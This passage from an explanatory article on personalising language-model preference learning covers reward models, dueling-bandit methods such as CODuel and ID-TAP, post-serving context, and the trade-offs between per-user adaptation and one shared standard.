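Adding a field for context is not enough, because a reward model may ignore the context it receives. The researchers told several models to give poor responses higher ratings, which should have reversed most of their choices. One public reward model, UltraRM, still picked the Arena voters' preferred response 72 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the trained model and 39 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo.

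### Inferring the user from a few choices

Users often don't state what they want, but their earlier choices may show it. Suppose 60 per cent of students prefer analogies and 40 per cent prefer proofs, and each student picks the preferred style 80 per cent of the time. If a new student picks a proof, the chance that this student prefers proofs rises from 40 to 73 per cent, and a second proof raises it to 91 per cent. The system can infer this so quickly because it already has data from other students on which preferences are common.

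Pitis and colleagues tried a version of this with five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo chose between responses as each user would, then wrote a description of the user from a small sample of those choices. Their reward model predicted 52.8 per cent of the choices correctly without a description, 63.7 per cent with a description based on two choices, and 76.2 per cent with one based on 32. With the true profile, it predicted 80.3 per cent correctly. The gain varied widely between users, and for one user accuracy rose only from 53.0 to 60.5 per cent with a description based on 32 choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) examines the same problem with Bradley–Terry rewards, specifically whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few examples.

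A contextual dueling bandit can also choose which comparisons to request from each user. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built such a system for tutoring. A student asks 24 questions, and for each one the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, such as a proof, a worked example or a guiding question. Their method, CODuel, works as follows:

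1. It starts with a distribution of likely preferences, learned from students who have finished.
2. For each question, it picks two styles by weighing the expected regret now against what the student's choice would reveal for later questions.
3. After each choice, it updates its estimate of what this student prefers.
4. When the session ends, it adds the student's record to the data and refits the distribution.

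CODuel uses the shared distribution only while it predicts finished students' choices better than a learner that treats each student separately. In a simulation where students had nothing in common, CODuel with this check had about the same regret as separate learning. Without the check, its regret was 13 per cent higher than that of separate learning.

The system must always show two different styles, so some regret is unavoidable. Choosing pairs at random adds avoidable regret, and the table gives the share of it that each method removed in three groups of 350 student sessions. The students and topics were new to the method.

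| Method | Eight written profiles | Combined traits | Combined traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Each student learned separately | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best linear rule for each student, found in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Most of CODuel's advantage over separate learning came from the data on earlier students. The advantage grew as more students finished, from about 15 per cent less avoidable regret per student in the first quarter of the run to about 29 per cent less in the last. Planning ahead in step 2 made no statistically significant difference in the development tests.

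Language models played all the students. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on the students' behalf. The main simulator agreed with one of them 74 per cent of the time and with the other 73 per cent, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70 per cent of the time. This supports using the simulator to infer preferences from written profiles, but it doesn't show that real students have such preferences. Puech and colleagues also note that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best.

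### Four hundred descriptions of one user

Six styles may be too few to capture what someone wants. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, had a language model write 400 descriptions of each user from that user's history. Their method, ID-TAP, then looks for the description that produces the best response to the current request. It makes ten comparisons per request, in four steps:

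1. A neural network scores every description for the request, and the highest-scoring one becomes the champion.
2. For each possible challenger, the method estimates how far its score trails the champion's and how much a duel would reduce uncertainty about the ranking.
3. It picks the challenger with the lowest ratio of squared gap to expected reduction in uncertainty.
4. The user compares the two responses, and the method updates its estimates.

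ID-TAP starts each new search using results from similar earlier requests. Across seven datasets, a language-model judge chose ID-TAP's final response over an unoptimised one 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 79.3 per cent for the best other method.

In each search, a simulated user made the ten choices by picking the response closer to a reference answer, usually a text that the real user had written. The final judge used a reference in the same way. The result therefore shows that the method can find a description that matches a known target, but a real user has no finished answer to compare with and may choose less consistently.

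The method's way of choosing a challenger also contributed little. On three datasets, the researchers measured how much the final response overlapped with the reference, on a scale where the best method for each request scores 1. The full method scored 0.783, 0.664 and 0.629, while a version with a random challenger scored 0.778, 0.644 and 0.618. When both descriptions in each duel were random, the scores fell to 0.615, 0.516 and 0.507. Most of the improvement over random duels therefore came from keeping the current best description in every duel.

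The two systems also require very different amounts of effort from the user. A CODuel student makes one choice per question and gets two usable answers. With ID-TAP, a user might have to read 20 responses before getting the final one, which is hard to justify for a short email but perhaps not for a long report.

### Information that arrives after the choice

Some of the information a preference depends on can't be in the prompt because nobody knows it yet. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of food delivery. The customer's enjoyment depends on the cuisine, which the system knows in advance, and on the delivery time and the food's temperature, which are known only after delivery. For a coding assistant, the later information might be how fast each program runs.

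Let x be the features of an option that the system knows beforehand and y those it sees afterwards. Oh assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of both. Each round has four steps:

1. A neural network predicts y from x for every option.
2. The learner shows the option with the highest estimated reward and an uncertain rival, much as CoLSTIM does.
3. It then sees the actual y for both options, and later finds out which one won.
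4. It uses the actual y to improve the network's predictions and the estimated weights.

If the learner ignored y, it could attribute losses to a restaurant's cuisine when they were due to slow delivery. Recording y lets it learn how much delivery speed matters and apply this to other restaurants whose delivery times it can predict. It can't predict delays from road accidents, and Oh's regret doesn't count the resulting losses as mistakes.

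The regret bound depends on how quickly the predictions improve. If their error shrinks as 1/√t after t observations, regret grows as √T, as in other linear dueling bandits. If the error shrinks only as 1/t^(1/4), regret can grow as T^(3/4). For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000. The bound also has terms for delayed results and for results that an adversary has reversed.

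Oh's method had lower regret than earlier algorithms in simulations with 2,000 rounds and ten options. It also did better on three public classification datasets, where Oh hid some features until after the choice and treated the class label as the reward. None of the tests involved a language model or human choices. The theory requires y to arrive immediately, even if the result of the duel is late. But a user may not find out for months whether advice about a career or a loan was good.

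To protect against false results, the method gives less weight to comparisons with unusual features. Those may be the only comparisons from a small group of users, and Oh warns that such methods could filter out legitimate minority feedback as noise.

### The cost of more context

Each fact a developer adds to the context leaves fewer comparisons for each case. Ten yes-or-no facts about a user define 1,024 groups, so 10,000 comparisons would give about ten per group, too few to detect a 67–33 split. Shared features reduce the problem, but they pull unusual users towards the average. In Puech and colleagues' test with eight written profiles, two existing methods that learn a population average did worse than learning about each student separately.

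The system also needs a way to get the missing information. A student may not want to tell a chatbot how much their family earns. If the system guesses from spelling or address, it may hide the grant from a student who needs it, and the student won't know that another response was available. Asking "Would you like to see aid for low-income families?" takes one turn and lets the student decide.

Knowing which group each person belongs to doesn't fully reveal how strong each group's preference is either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the minority in the 60/40 example picks a over b only about once in 22,000 comparisons. At probabilities this close to zero, a preference of 10 units is hard to distinguish from one of 8. If one group also judges more carefully than another, its larger fitted gap may reflect less noise rather than a stronger preference. Preference strength matters here only when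 everyone must get the same response, since otherwise each group can get the one it prefers.

### The case for one shared standard

Personalisation is easiest to defend for choices that mainly affect the person asking, such as proof or analogy, and harder when a response affects other people. A user who asks for a threatening message to a neighbour may prefer the most frightening draft, but the neighbour has no part in the comparison. The reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on helpfulness scored harmful responses to jailbreak prompts higher slightly more than half the time. Adapting more accurately to users who make such requests would do more harm.

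A shared standard also makes a system easier to check. If everyone gets the same answer to a question about vaccines, outsiders can test that answer and users can compare the answers they received. A shared standard also takes fewer comparisons to learn, because every comparison is evidence about the same reward.

A single standard can also favour compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda winner as a response that no group of annotators strongly objects to, which may be preferable to one that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. But Borda count measures how many rivals a response beats, not how strongly people object. The original 60/40 example has no compromise option, and Borda count picks a, which 40 per cent of people dislike by 10 units.

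A developer who wants the standard to reflect stakes needs evidence beyond comparisons, such as ratings, interviews or data on later outcomes for users. But people can exaggerate their ratings, and the average of 4.0 for b assumes that one rating point means the same to everyone. Someone has to decide whether to accept that assumption, count how many people prefer each option, or give priority to those with the most to lose.

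A shared standard can allow different responses. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable responses to one target. A developer could instead set common limits on accuracy and harm to others, and let users' comparisons decide only among the responses that meet them. The college assistant could adapt its tone and length to each student, but would have to mention the Pell Grant to all of them.
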